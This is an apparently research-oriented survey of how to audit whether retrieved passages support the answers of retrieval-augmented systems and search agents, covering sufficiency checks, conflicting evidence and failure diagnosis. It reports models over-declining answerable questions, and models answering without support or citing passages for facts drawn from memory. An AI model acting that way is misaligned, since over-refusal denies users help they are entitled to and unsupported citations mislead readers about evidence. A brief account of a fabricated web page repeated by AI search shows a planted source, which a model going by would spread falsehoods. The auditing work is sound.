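# Auditing whether retrieved evidence warrants the claims of a retrieval-augmented system

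## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and what an audit can ask of it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers a question using the retrieved passages, often citing them. Many people encounter RAG through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. More than two billion users see these summaries, according to Google figures reported in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

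An audit of a retrieval-augmented system checks whether the retrieved passages justify what the model wrote. A correct answer does not show that they do, since the model may have learned the fact in training and might have produced it whatever the search returned. A cited passage can also be about the right person but lack the one fact the answer needs. These failures need different repairs, but *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) points out that tests that score only the final answer often do not distinguish them.

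### From question to cited answer

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives an example with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" and three one-line passages. The first names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, the second gives Bong's birth year, 1969, and the third is about an award the film won in 2019.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short passages, or chunks. It converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and stores the vectors in an index. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this offline phase document indexing. A chunk can lose the heading or date that made clear what it was about, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing headings, timestamps and authorship with each chunk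 and letting neighbouring chunks overlap slightly.

The system turns a question into one or more search queries, converts those into vectors as well, and finds the passages whose vectors are closest. It ranks them and keeps the top few, a number usually written *k*. A semantic search returns its *k* best passages even if the answer isn't in the index, which Chen and colleagues contrast with a web cache that reports a miss when a page is absent. In the Parasite example, the question contains the film's title but not the director's name, so the useless passage about the award may well rank above the passage about Bong's birth, which never mentions the film.

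Next the system removes duplicates, bundles the remaining passages with their sources and dates, and gives them to the model with the question. All of this text is the supplied context. The model then writes an answer, usually with instructions to draw on the passages and cite one for each statement. These instructions do not guarantee that the answer comes from the passages, because a language model can also state many facts from training alone. Researchers call this its parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A citation looks the same whether the model took the statement from the passages or from parametric memory.

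Many newer systems repeat these steps several times. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats orchestration, the coordination of the steps, as a separate component alongside indexing and retrieval. A system that repeats the steps could find Bong Joon-ho's name in the first Parasite passage, then run a second search for his year of birth.

The name RAG goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, and gave it Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Where most later systems put all the passages before the model at once, one version of theirs considered the answer that each passage would lead to and weighted it by how well the passage matched the question:

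p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the top *k* passages, so an answer scores well if highly ranked passages make it likely. Training adjusted the model and the query side of the retriever together to make the right answers more probable, without labels for which passage to retrieve. It therefore rewarded good evidence only to the extent that the evidence helped produce those answers.

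The results partly support this. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, since a system that can only copy text would have scored zero on these cases. An auditor would want to recheck those answers, though some of the passages may have held clues that supported the answer without containing its exact words. The two sources can even mix within a title. When the system wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*, but no passage stood out for the words that followed. BART on its own, given "The Sun", could complete the title from memory.

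### Truth and support

An answer usually contains several claims, or statements that can be checked separately. "Bong Joon-ho, who directed Parasite, was born in 1969" contains two. The first passage bears on who directed the film and the second on when he was born, so citing only the second would leave the claim about directing unsupported.

A passage supports a claim if it gives adequate grounds for it. In 2023 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offered a test for this under the name "attributable to identified sources". Put "According to this source" in front of the statement, and ask whether an ordinary listener who has the source at hand would agree with the resulting sentence. The test deliberately leaves open whether the source is right. Truth and support can therefore come apart, which gives four combinations:

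| | The passages support the claim | The passages do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "Born in 1969", from a passage that gives 1969 | "Born in 1969", from passages about the director's name and the award |
| **The claim is false** | "Born in 1959", from a passage that misprints the year as 1959 | "Born in 1959", from a passage that gives 1969 |

A score for correct answers cannot identify claims that are true but unsupported, which seem to be common. At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi ran the questions in SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions, through Google and checked the resulting AI Overviews. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, reports that 91% of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could assess in early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct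 and had support in the cited text for every claim. Oumi also compared overviews for 158 questions before and after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share with correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Oumi judged correctness on the answer to the question but judged support on everything in the overview, so an overview with a well-supported answer and one unsupported detail counts as not fully supported. The newspaper article, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives 37% and 56% as the shares of *correct* answers that lacked full support under the two models. In Webb's breakdown, those are shares of all 158 overviews, and the shares of correct overviews are about 42% and 60%. Oumi sells tools for building such checkers. Google objected that the test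 questions contain errors and do not resemble real searches.

Xu and colleagues used trending searches instead, and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews. Oumi's figure was about a third. Oumi asked different questions and compared each claim with the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues collected the whole page. A rate of unsupported claims means little unless the auditor says which text counts as evidence.

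A claim can be false but supported when the source itself is wrong. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An audit of support would pass those answers because the page contains what they repeated. Catching the error requires separately judging whether the source is reliable.

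The Miami Herald article describes a false and unsupported claim about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Google's overview stated that there was no record of Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him among its inductees. The cited page contradicts the claim, which is worse than failing to support it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) separates refuted claims from ungrounded ones, which may be true although nothing retrieved supports them. Sources can also support conflicting answers. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, though the museum opened in May 1986. One of the pages it cited, a Wikipedia article, gave both years.

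Other authors call the two properties correctness and faithfulness. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, adds a case that the table omits. An answer that only acknowledges missing evidence can be faithful and still count as incorrect if the system could have answered the question.

### The questions an audit can ask

The Parasite example illustrates the main questions an auditor can ask. Do the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question? The first two together do, while the first and third do not, although both are about the film. Did the system search and reason well? Here, that means recognizing that it needed the director's name before it could look for a birth year, and stopping once it had both. What controlled the answer? If someone changed the year in the second passage to 1959, the answer might change with it, or the model might still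 give 1969 from memory. Does the cited passage support the claim? The birth-year passage does, but the award passage does not. Is the claim too strong for its evidence? "Bong Joon-ho was born on September 14, 1969" is true, but a passage that gives only the year does not warrant the day and month.

A system that does well on one audit question may do poorly on another. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, note that a passage can support a claim even when the model produced the claim from parametric memory. If the model writes "1969" from memory and then cites the second passage, a reader who checks the passage will find that it supports the claim. The difference is visible only when the passage and the memory disagree. Ozturk and Aydiner also ask whether a reviewer could recover the evidence later, since a system may cite the right passage from a document that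 someone then overwrites.

### Changing the evidence and holding the question fixed

An auditor cannot tell from a single answer what controlled it, because that depends on what the system would have written with different evidence. Many audits therefore use paired contrasts, which are two versions of one test item meant to differ in a single respect. For the Parasite question, one version supplies the passage that names the director and the passage with the birth year. The other replaces the birth-year passage with the one about the award. Both versions contain two passages, but a reader can work out the year only from the first version. A system that goes by its evidence should answer 1969 for the first version and decline to answer for the second. If it answers 1969 both times, the year in the second answer did not come from the passages.

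Auditors like the design because it holds so much constant. The wording of the question, its difficulty and whatever the model has stored about Bong Joon-ho are the same on both sides, so they cannot explain a difference in the answers. If the auditor instead compared two unrelated sets of questions, one with good evidence and one without, the answers might differ because the first set was about more famous films. The design also makes labelling easier, because whoever removed the birth year knows which side lacks it and, in simple cases, needs no expert to label the two.

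Deswal extended the idea from two versions to four. The test takes 40 questions from SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions, and presents each in four versions: with a supporting passage, with the same passage among irrelevant ones, with only irrelevant passages, and with the supporting passage and one that contradicts it. The system should answer with a citation in the first two cases, abstain in the third and flag the conflict in the fourth. Two outside annotators checked all 160 items without seeing the intended labels, and their judgments almost always matched those labels.

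One comparison shows how the extra versions can reveal a difference that a test of answer accuracy would miss. Deswal ran the small open model Qwen2.5 7B with a plain prompt and with a second prompt that told it to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before responding. On the questions that the passages could answer, accuracy was 73.8% with both prompts. When the supporting passage was removed, the model abstained on all 40 questions with the plain prompt but on only 8 with the second. In most of the other 32 cases, it reported a conflict that did not exist rather than answering from memory. The sample was small and came from one source, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

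All of this reasoning depends on the two sides differing only in the intended respect. This is hard to arrange, because replacing a passage changes its vocabulary as well as its facts.

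## Whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer

Retrieved passages are sufficient for a question if together they contain what someone would need to derive a complete answer, including any intermediate facts. Relevance is a weaker property. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question which states that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after room 404 of a famous laboratory, and asks which laboratory. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about how mistyped addresses and deleted pages cause 404 errors is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory.

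*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a question as having sufficient context if at least one answer exists that would be plausible given the information in the passages. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. The answer doesn't have to be true, and nobody has to know the true answer, so a system can run the check while it is serving a user. Checking sufficiency differs from checking support because it tests whether the passages yield any answer at all, rather than whether they support a particular claim.

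The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to guess. Passages stating that Alice is Bob's mother and that all of Alice's children were born in New York are enough to answer where Bob was born. A passage stating only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not. Ambiguity can also make a passage insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

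The definition does not refer to the model that will read the passages, so sufficiency is the same for a weak model and a strong one. Joren and colleagues think an ideal system would answer whenever the passages and the model's memory together allow it. That is a sensible goal for a product, but an auditor checking whether the passages justify an answer cannot fill gaps in the passages from memory.

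### How evidence falls short

Chen and colleagues describe three ways relevant passages can be insufficient to answer a question. The passages may cover only part of the question. Determining which of two films came out first requires both release dates, so passages that describe both films at length but date only one are insufficient. Passages may also stay on topic without containing the answer. The first two Parasite passages identify the director and give a birth year but don't name a place, so they cannot answer "Where was Parasite's director born?" Finally, the facts may be spread over several passages, as the director's name and birth year are, and the answer is lost if the search misses one of the passages or a checker considers them separately.

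Many checkers score passages separately and combine the scores. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) explains why the usual ways of combining them go wrong. Taking the highest score approves an answer when one passage looks supportive, even if another necessary fact is missing. Averaging lets neutral passages outweigh one that clearly refutes the answer. The SURE-RAG checker instead computes several features of the whole set, including how many claims the passages cover and how much the passages disagree. On a test built from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that often need facts from two Wikipedia articles, averaging scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and SURE-RAG scored 0.90. A model that read all the passages together scored 0.89, so the gain seems to come from treating the passages as a set rather than from SURE-RAG's particular features.

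Another approach is to write down what a question requires. Zhang (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, has a language model break each question into requirements, most of which a single fact can meet. The system, called Certify, searches for each requirement in turn, inserting the names and values it has already found, and checks that each passage is about the right person or thing. It then applies a mechanical rule:

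facts ← facts ∪ {conclusion of a step : every requirement of that step is among the facts}

The system starts with the facts that the passages state, adds whatever follows from them, and repeats until it can add nothing more. The passages are sufficient if the answer is among the results. Otherwise, Certify abstains and names the missing fact. This test distinguishes an answer that needs both of two dates from one that needs either, which a system can't do if it records only that each date is linked to the answer.

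Zhang tested this on questions paired with unanswerable versions, made by deleting from the whole collection the passages that state a deciding fact. On one dataset, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 40% of the unanswerable versions when it judged the passages as a whole alongside the list of requirements. It answered 14% when it judged a table of the values found for each requirement, and Certify's rule answered 8% from the same table. Apparently, a model can overlook missing evidence when it judges the passages as a whole, even if it would detect the gap in a table.

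Such a list also helps with questions that the passages answer only in part. *Sufficient Context* uses a yes-or-no label, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests of insufficient evidence score one answer per question. When a question has several parts, a system may be right to abstain on some of them but not others.

### What models do with insufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues needed labels for thousands of questions, so they used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to produce them. They prompted it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them, and then decide whether the context was sufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult test items. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the human labels on 81%.

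On three standard sets of questions, retrieval made four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B) more accurate overall but also less likely to abstain. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time. With passages, it abstained on only 18.6%.

The best-known figure from this work is a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Chen and colleagues cite it as a general result, but Rashtchian and Juan, who took part in the original research, attribute it to Gemma, the smallest of the four models. The two percentages also don't seem to cover the same questions. The first appears to cover all the questions in a set, and the second only the questions whose passages the rater found insufficient. Those questions may well be harder.

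The 115 items with human labels allow a cleaner, though small, comparison of sufficient and insufficient context. Insufficient context raised the rate of wrong answers far more for some models than for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly on 3.2% of the items with sufficient context and 36.5% of those without it, while the figures for GPT-4o were 12.7% and 15.4%.

Telling a model to abstain does not reliably stop it from answering when the evidence is insufficient. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the answerable questions. Larger models did better only up to a point. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions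 without sufficient evidence and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7%, though the smaller model also refused more than twice as many answerable questions.

These models are small, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash abstained on every insufficient item in Deswal's test, but that test is easier because only unrelated passages remain, and even small models can pass it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports weaker results for mid-sized commercial models. After one round of retrieval, GPT-5 mini correctly declined 70.3% of unanswerable questions, Gemini 3 Flash 71.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the most reluctant to answer in general, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. When GPT-5 mini could search repeatedly, the share of unanswerable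 questions it declined fell to 52.7%.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of bad evidence a test uses. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that small models told to abstain answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing from the passages, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. By Joren and colleagues' definition, however, a passage that supports a wrong answer can be sufficient, since it yields a plausible answer. The second set of results therefore measures whether models can recognize a bad source, and it shouldn't be averaged with the first.

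### Scoring sufficiency before the model answers

Chen and colleagues built RINSE ("Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence"), a scorer that judges the passages before any model writes an answer. It has three components, called readers, one for each way that evidence can be insufficient.

The content reader checks for parts of the question that the passages don't cover. It splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each piece in any single passage. The span reader is a small model trained to pick out answers in text. It compares its best candidate in each passage with the option that there is no answer. The cross-passage reader gives the question and the five most relevant passages to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. RINSE takes the model's internal state after reading, without having it generate any text, and measures how far that state points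 in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in the training data.

All three raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, even if the extra passages are useless. RINSE therefore subtracts the score that would be typical for a set of that size, puts the three results on a common scale, and adds them with equal weight:

sufficiency score = Σ (raw score − typical score for that number of passages − mean) / standard deviation

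The sum runs over the three readers, and the mean and standard deviation come from the size-corrected scores in the training data. Equal weights are a compromise, since different readers do best on different tests.

Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of items, one with sufficient evidence and one without. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the sufficient item gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets. Self-RAG, which grades the relevance of each passage, was the best of ten earlier methods and averaged 0.746. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model used as the frontier comparison, scored 0.784 when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

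| Dataset | What makes one side insufficient | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna | Four methods that read an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A question the passage cannot answer | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 | 0.586–0.699 |
| IIRC | A different question, often with different passages | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.602–0.627 |
| NeoQA | Needed articles are missing | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.503–0.520 |
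| HotpotQA | Another passage replaces a needed one | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 | 0.539–0.590 |
| MuSiQue | Other passages replace the needed ones | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.544–0.571 |
| New Wikipedia articles | A question the passage cannot answer | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 | 0.589–0.929 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.562–0.647 |

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less impressive than it looks because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels. It therefore tied on 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and got half credit for them, while RINSE's finely graded scores rarely tie. The format can matter a great deal. A local 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.540 when it wrote out a label, but 0.664 when Chen and colleagues used a shorter prompt and read off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". A graded score from GPT-6 Luna might well close the gap.

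Constructed pairs can also contain cues that reveal which side is sufficient, and Chen and colleagues found several in theirs. A further test instead compared the passages that two real search methods returned for the same question, in 3,149 cases where only one method had found all the necessary passages. RINSE and GPT-6 Luna scored nearly the same, at 0.813 and 0.800, while Self-RAG fell to 0.674. RINSE needs much less computation than a large model, taking about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

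### Whether the check should come before the answer

Chen and colleagues argue that a system should check whether its evidence is sufficient before generating an answer. A checker that reads the answer may attribute to the passages information the model had already learned. Training a model to abstain can have the same flaw, because rewards for correct answers teach it which questions it can answer from memory, regardless of the retrieved passages. Checking first also saves the computation spent on unsupported answers and works with any model, including one available only through an API.

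The main evidence is the result on NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events that no model can have memorized. The four methods that judge a generated answer, for example by asking the model how confident it is, scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance. RINSE scored 0.773, and its content reader alone scored 0.799.

This result doesn't show that the order of the steps made the difference. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers for those four methods. When Chen and colleagues asked the same model, before it had written any answer, whether the documents were sufficient, it scored 0.500 on NeoQA. A weak model could explain both failures. NeoQA also can't show that memory misleads a checker, because the model has no memory of the events. The argument about memory still seems right to me in principle, because a memorized fact can't make the passages more complete, but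 it needs to be tested with a stronger model and familiar facts.

An early check can also stop a system from answering when the passages are sufficient. Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a scorer can order two sets of passages, whereas a working system has one set and must choose a cut-off. RINSE orders most pairs correctly, but the gain was modest when Chen and colleagues put it in front of their 12 models. The average share of insufficient items that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient items they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%.

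A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient also withholds correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases, because they remembered the answer, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or got a missing link from the passages. They therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points. A company might reasonably prefer this policy, but an auditor would still have to record many of the correct answers given with insufficient context as unsupported.

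Checking that the passages are sufficient before the model answers does not replace checking the answer itself, because the model may write a different answer from the one the passages support. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly on 14.3% of the items that humans had labelled sufficient.

Qiu and colleagues compared checking whether evidence is sufficient with detecting hallucinations (answers that the source text does not support). Their checker, SURE-RAG, receives a proposed answer along with the passages and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. On their HotpotQA test, SURE-RAG scored 0.8951 and GPT-4o scored 0.7284. On HaluBench, a public dataset for detecting hallucinations, SURE-RAG scored 0.3343 and GPT-4o scored 0.7389. Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking sufficiency and detecting hallucinations are distinct problems. But they had trained SURE-RAG on examples from the first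 test and not on HaluBench, which has longer answers and different labels. The reversal may show only that a specialized checker does poorly on data unlike its training data. Either way, a high score on one task is poor evidence of ability on the other.

### Sufficient passages that contradict one another

Retrieved passages can contain enough to support two conflicting answers. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, created such cases by adding altered copies of documents to a small collection. One document dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, and its altered copy gave 28 January. The system retrieved both dates and answered with the correct one, 21 January. A check of the answer alone would have passed it, but the audit gave it a consistency score of 0.41 out of 1 and identified the conflicting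 date.

Retrieval scores did not reveal the altered copies. Of the four collections that González and Díaz tested, the one containing these copies had the highest average similarity between questions and retrieved passages, but the lowest average consistency. This makes sense, since a passage with the wrong date is just as much about the execution as one with the right date. The consistency scores need caution because the same model, Mistral Small 4, wrote the answers and scored them, and González and Díaz did not validate the scores against independent judgments. The explanation that names the two dates is more useful than the score.

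Researchers disagree about whether contradictory passages can count as sufficient. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory context as insufficient, while Zhang treats sufficiency and contradiction as separate properties. Under Zhang's definition, adding a passage can never make sufficient evidence insufficient, but a passage with a conflicting value can change the decision to answer. Zhang's approach is more useful for an audit because the two problems need different repairs. If a date is missing, the system needs to search again, but if the passages give two different dates, it needs a reason to prefer one source.

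Detecting the conflict is harder than defining it. Certify treats two values as the same if their word overlap passes a threshold of 0.6. "21 January 1793" and "28 January 1793" share two of their three words, an overlap of 0.67, so Certify would count them as one date and miss the contradiction.

*EviBench* (2026), a test of questions about products, counts a conflict only when sources disagree about the same fact and nothing available resolves the disagreement. The system should then abstain and cite both sources. A discrepancy about something else shouldn't stop it from answering if the evidence is otherwise sufficient.

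Few systems are good at recognizing when evidence is insufficient or conflicting. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models relied on one source and failed to compare it with the others. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction, but it also had the highest rate of needlessly declining to answer, at about 26%. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), no entrant in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

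## Whether the system searched and reasoned well over what it found

Even if a collection contains sufficient evidence, a system still has to find and combine it. Retrieval reasoning is the series of steps by which a system decides what to search for, what to read, how to combine what it reads and when to stop. An auditor has to examine these steps separately from the answer. For the Parasite question, a system might search once, find only the passage about the award, and answer "1969" from memory, which is correct but not supported by anything it found. Another system might search sensibly, finding the director's name and then looking up Bong's year of birth, but answer wrongly because the page it opens misprints the year as 1959.

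Tang and colleagues note that researchers still mostly use final answers to evaluate systems that search repeatedly, though these answers don't show how often a system searched or which searches it needed. One alternative is to have a judge grade the steps. The rubric in *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) has five scores, each from 0 to 2, for whether the system uses the key facts it found, keeps track of who and what those facts are about, aims each search at the missing fact, stops at the right time, and bases its answer on the retrieved text. The judge must not check the final answer against outside knowledge, so a lucky guess gets no credit for being right.

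### Four events in a search log

An auditor can also use the log of a run, which records each search, what it returned and what the system did next, to trace what happened to a document. A document is retrieved when the search engine ranks it among the best matches, shown when it appears in the results that the model receives, opened when the model requests text from inside it, and used when it contributes to the answer. A log can record the first three events directly, but the auditor has to infer use, for example from a later search containing a name that appeared only in that document.

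Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, built a method called checkpoint auditing on these events. They tested agents, systems in which a model chooses its own next action, on 540 questions that each describe one scientific paper. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and had to identify the paper. At each turn, it could search an index, look for evidence inside a chosen paper, or answer, and the software saved the action and its result as a checkpoint. Li and Zhao matched the checkpoints to the right paper only after the run. The software can do this by comparing the papers' identifiers, so it needs no judgment about the agent's reasoning.

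Li and Zhao sorted the wrong answers by how far the agent got with the right paper. The table compares an agent told to search using the question word for word with one told to write short keyword queries.

| Outcome | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 540 | 96 (17.8%) | 133 (24.6%) |
| Wrong answers | 444 | 407 |
| Right paper never shown | 333 (75.0% of wrong answers) | 64 (15.7%) |
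| Right paper shown but not opened | 67 (15.1%) | 277 (68.1%) |
| Right paper opened, answer still wrong | 44 (9.9%) | 66 (16.2%) |

Keyword queries raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but they changed the typical failure. In most of the remaining failures, the right paper had appeared in the search results. An engineer who saw only the accuracy might miss this and keep improving the search engine. Position in the list doesn't fully explain why the agent overlooked the paper, since the agent never opened it in 83 of the 175 cases where it first appeared among the top five results. Limits on text or turns may explain some of the failures, since 167 of the 277 runs in which the agent saw the paper but didn't open it ended at one of those limits.

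Li and Zhao tried to make the agent read more by adding a rule. If the agent tried to search again or answer before looking inside one of the papers it had just found, the software opened the highest-ranked unread one. The agent looked inside papers 27% more often, but it opened the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Only 22 of the 1,720 readings the software forced were of the right paper. The number of correct answers stayed at 133, because 60 answers went from wrong to right and 60 went from right to wrong. Li and Zhao ran each version once, so they can't say how many answers would have changed if they had rerun the same version.

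These categories still leave some runs open to interpretation. Li and Zhao's counts imply that the keyword agent gave eight correct answers without opening the right paper. The search listing may have been enough, or the agent may have guessed. A wrong answer after opening the right paper doesn't prove bad reasoning, because each look inside returned at most three short excerpts, which may have lacked the necessary detail. The test collection also made the right papers easier to find, because about half of its full-text papers were answers to questions in the wider benchmark. The share of right papers never shown would probably be higher in an ordinary collection.

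### Finding the decision that went wrong

Checkpoint auditing shows how far an agent got, but not why it failed. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find the cause. They collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open models, averaging 73 messages each. For each run, an expert marked the critical step, chose one root cause and wrote a repair. The critical step is the earliest decision that established the error and that, if corrected, could still have led to the right answer.

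SearchAuditor, their automated system, makes three reading passes over a failed run:

- The holistic pass reads the whole run without a set procedure.
- The backward pass splits the question into its conditions. It traces each condition that lacks evidence back to the decision where the agent committed itself without checking.
- The forward pass lists what the question requires and then follows the agent's decisions in order, looking for the earliest one that set the run on the wrong path.

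The same model then compares the three reports with the original messages and settles on a step and a cause. It can accept a report that disagrees with the other two if the messages support it.

The experts' labels give this breakdown of the root causes:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Kept, dropped or compared possible answers badly | 27.2% |
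| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or opened the key evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a source without checking its reliability or original text | 16.5% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, thing or date | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, for no more specific reason | 3.0% |

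In one case of constraint neglect, a trick question asked an agent for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because by Fermat's Last Theorem a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes. The agent considered 1729, which is famous for being the sum of two cubes in two ways. It noted that 1729 couldn't be the answer because it is not a cube, but then gave it as the final answer.

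Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures. In 25% of the runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. This fits Li and Zhao's results for keyword search, but the exact share of retrieval failures depends on which runs the researchers kept. The annotators discarded runs in which something outside the agent's control, such as a search engine that returned nothing, kept the evidence from appearing. The share also depends on how much an agent searches. Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% among those that searched most.

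SearchAuditor agreed with the human labels only moderately. Running on GPT-5.5, it chose the annotator's exact critical step in 44.9% of runs, and a step within the range the annotator considered acceptable in 58.7%. It chose the same root cause in 54.8%. It matched both the cause and an acceptable step in 38.1%, compared with 32.9% when GPT-5.5 read the run once and gave a verdict. Some of the disagreement may come from how the runs were labelled. Only one person labelled each run, and two experts might well disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive. The annotators also started from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have influenced their choices.

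A further test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels. Liang and colleagues rewound failed runs to the step that SearchAuditor had identified, inserted its advice, and let the agent continue. With this advice, the open model Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 37 of 213 questions it had failed before. It answered 20 when it started again from scratch, and 12 when it was given a general instruction to reconsider at the same step. It answered only 9 with advice that GPT-5.5 wrote after a single reading, so help from a second model doesn't explain the gain. SearchAuditor's diagnoses seem useful even though they often differ from an expert's.

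### When perfect passages do worse than a search

If agents often mishandle evidence they have already found, giving them perfect evidence may not be enough. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,186 chemistry questions, each requiring a chain of one to four facts, or hops. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered under three conditions: with no passages, with the "gold context" (exactly the paragraphs from which the question was built), and with iterative retrieval, which allowed up to five searches. Each search returned ten passages, and the model wrote a partial answer before searching again.

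Average accuracy was 37.2% without passages, 69.1% with the gold context and 80.9% with iterative retrieval. All eleven models did better with iterative retrieval than with the gold context, but the gain varied widely. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 82.0%, and Mistral Large's rose from 72.6% to 75.3%.

Most of the gain from iterative retrieval over supplying the gold context seems to come from the model writing out its reasoning, though Astaraki and colleagues argue that searching in stages keeps a model focused on a few passages and lets it correct an early mistake. Given the gold context, GPT-4o wrote only 10 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, so it answered without written working. When Astaraki and colleagues gave it the same paragraphs and told it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, closing 85% of the gap to its score with iterative retrieval. The same instruction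 closed 78% and 81% of the gap for two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

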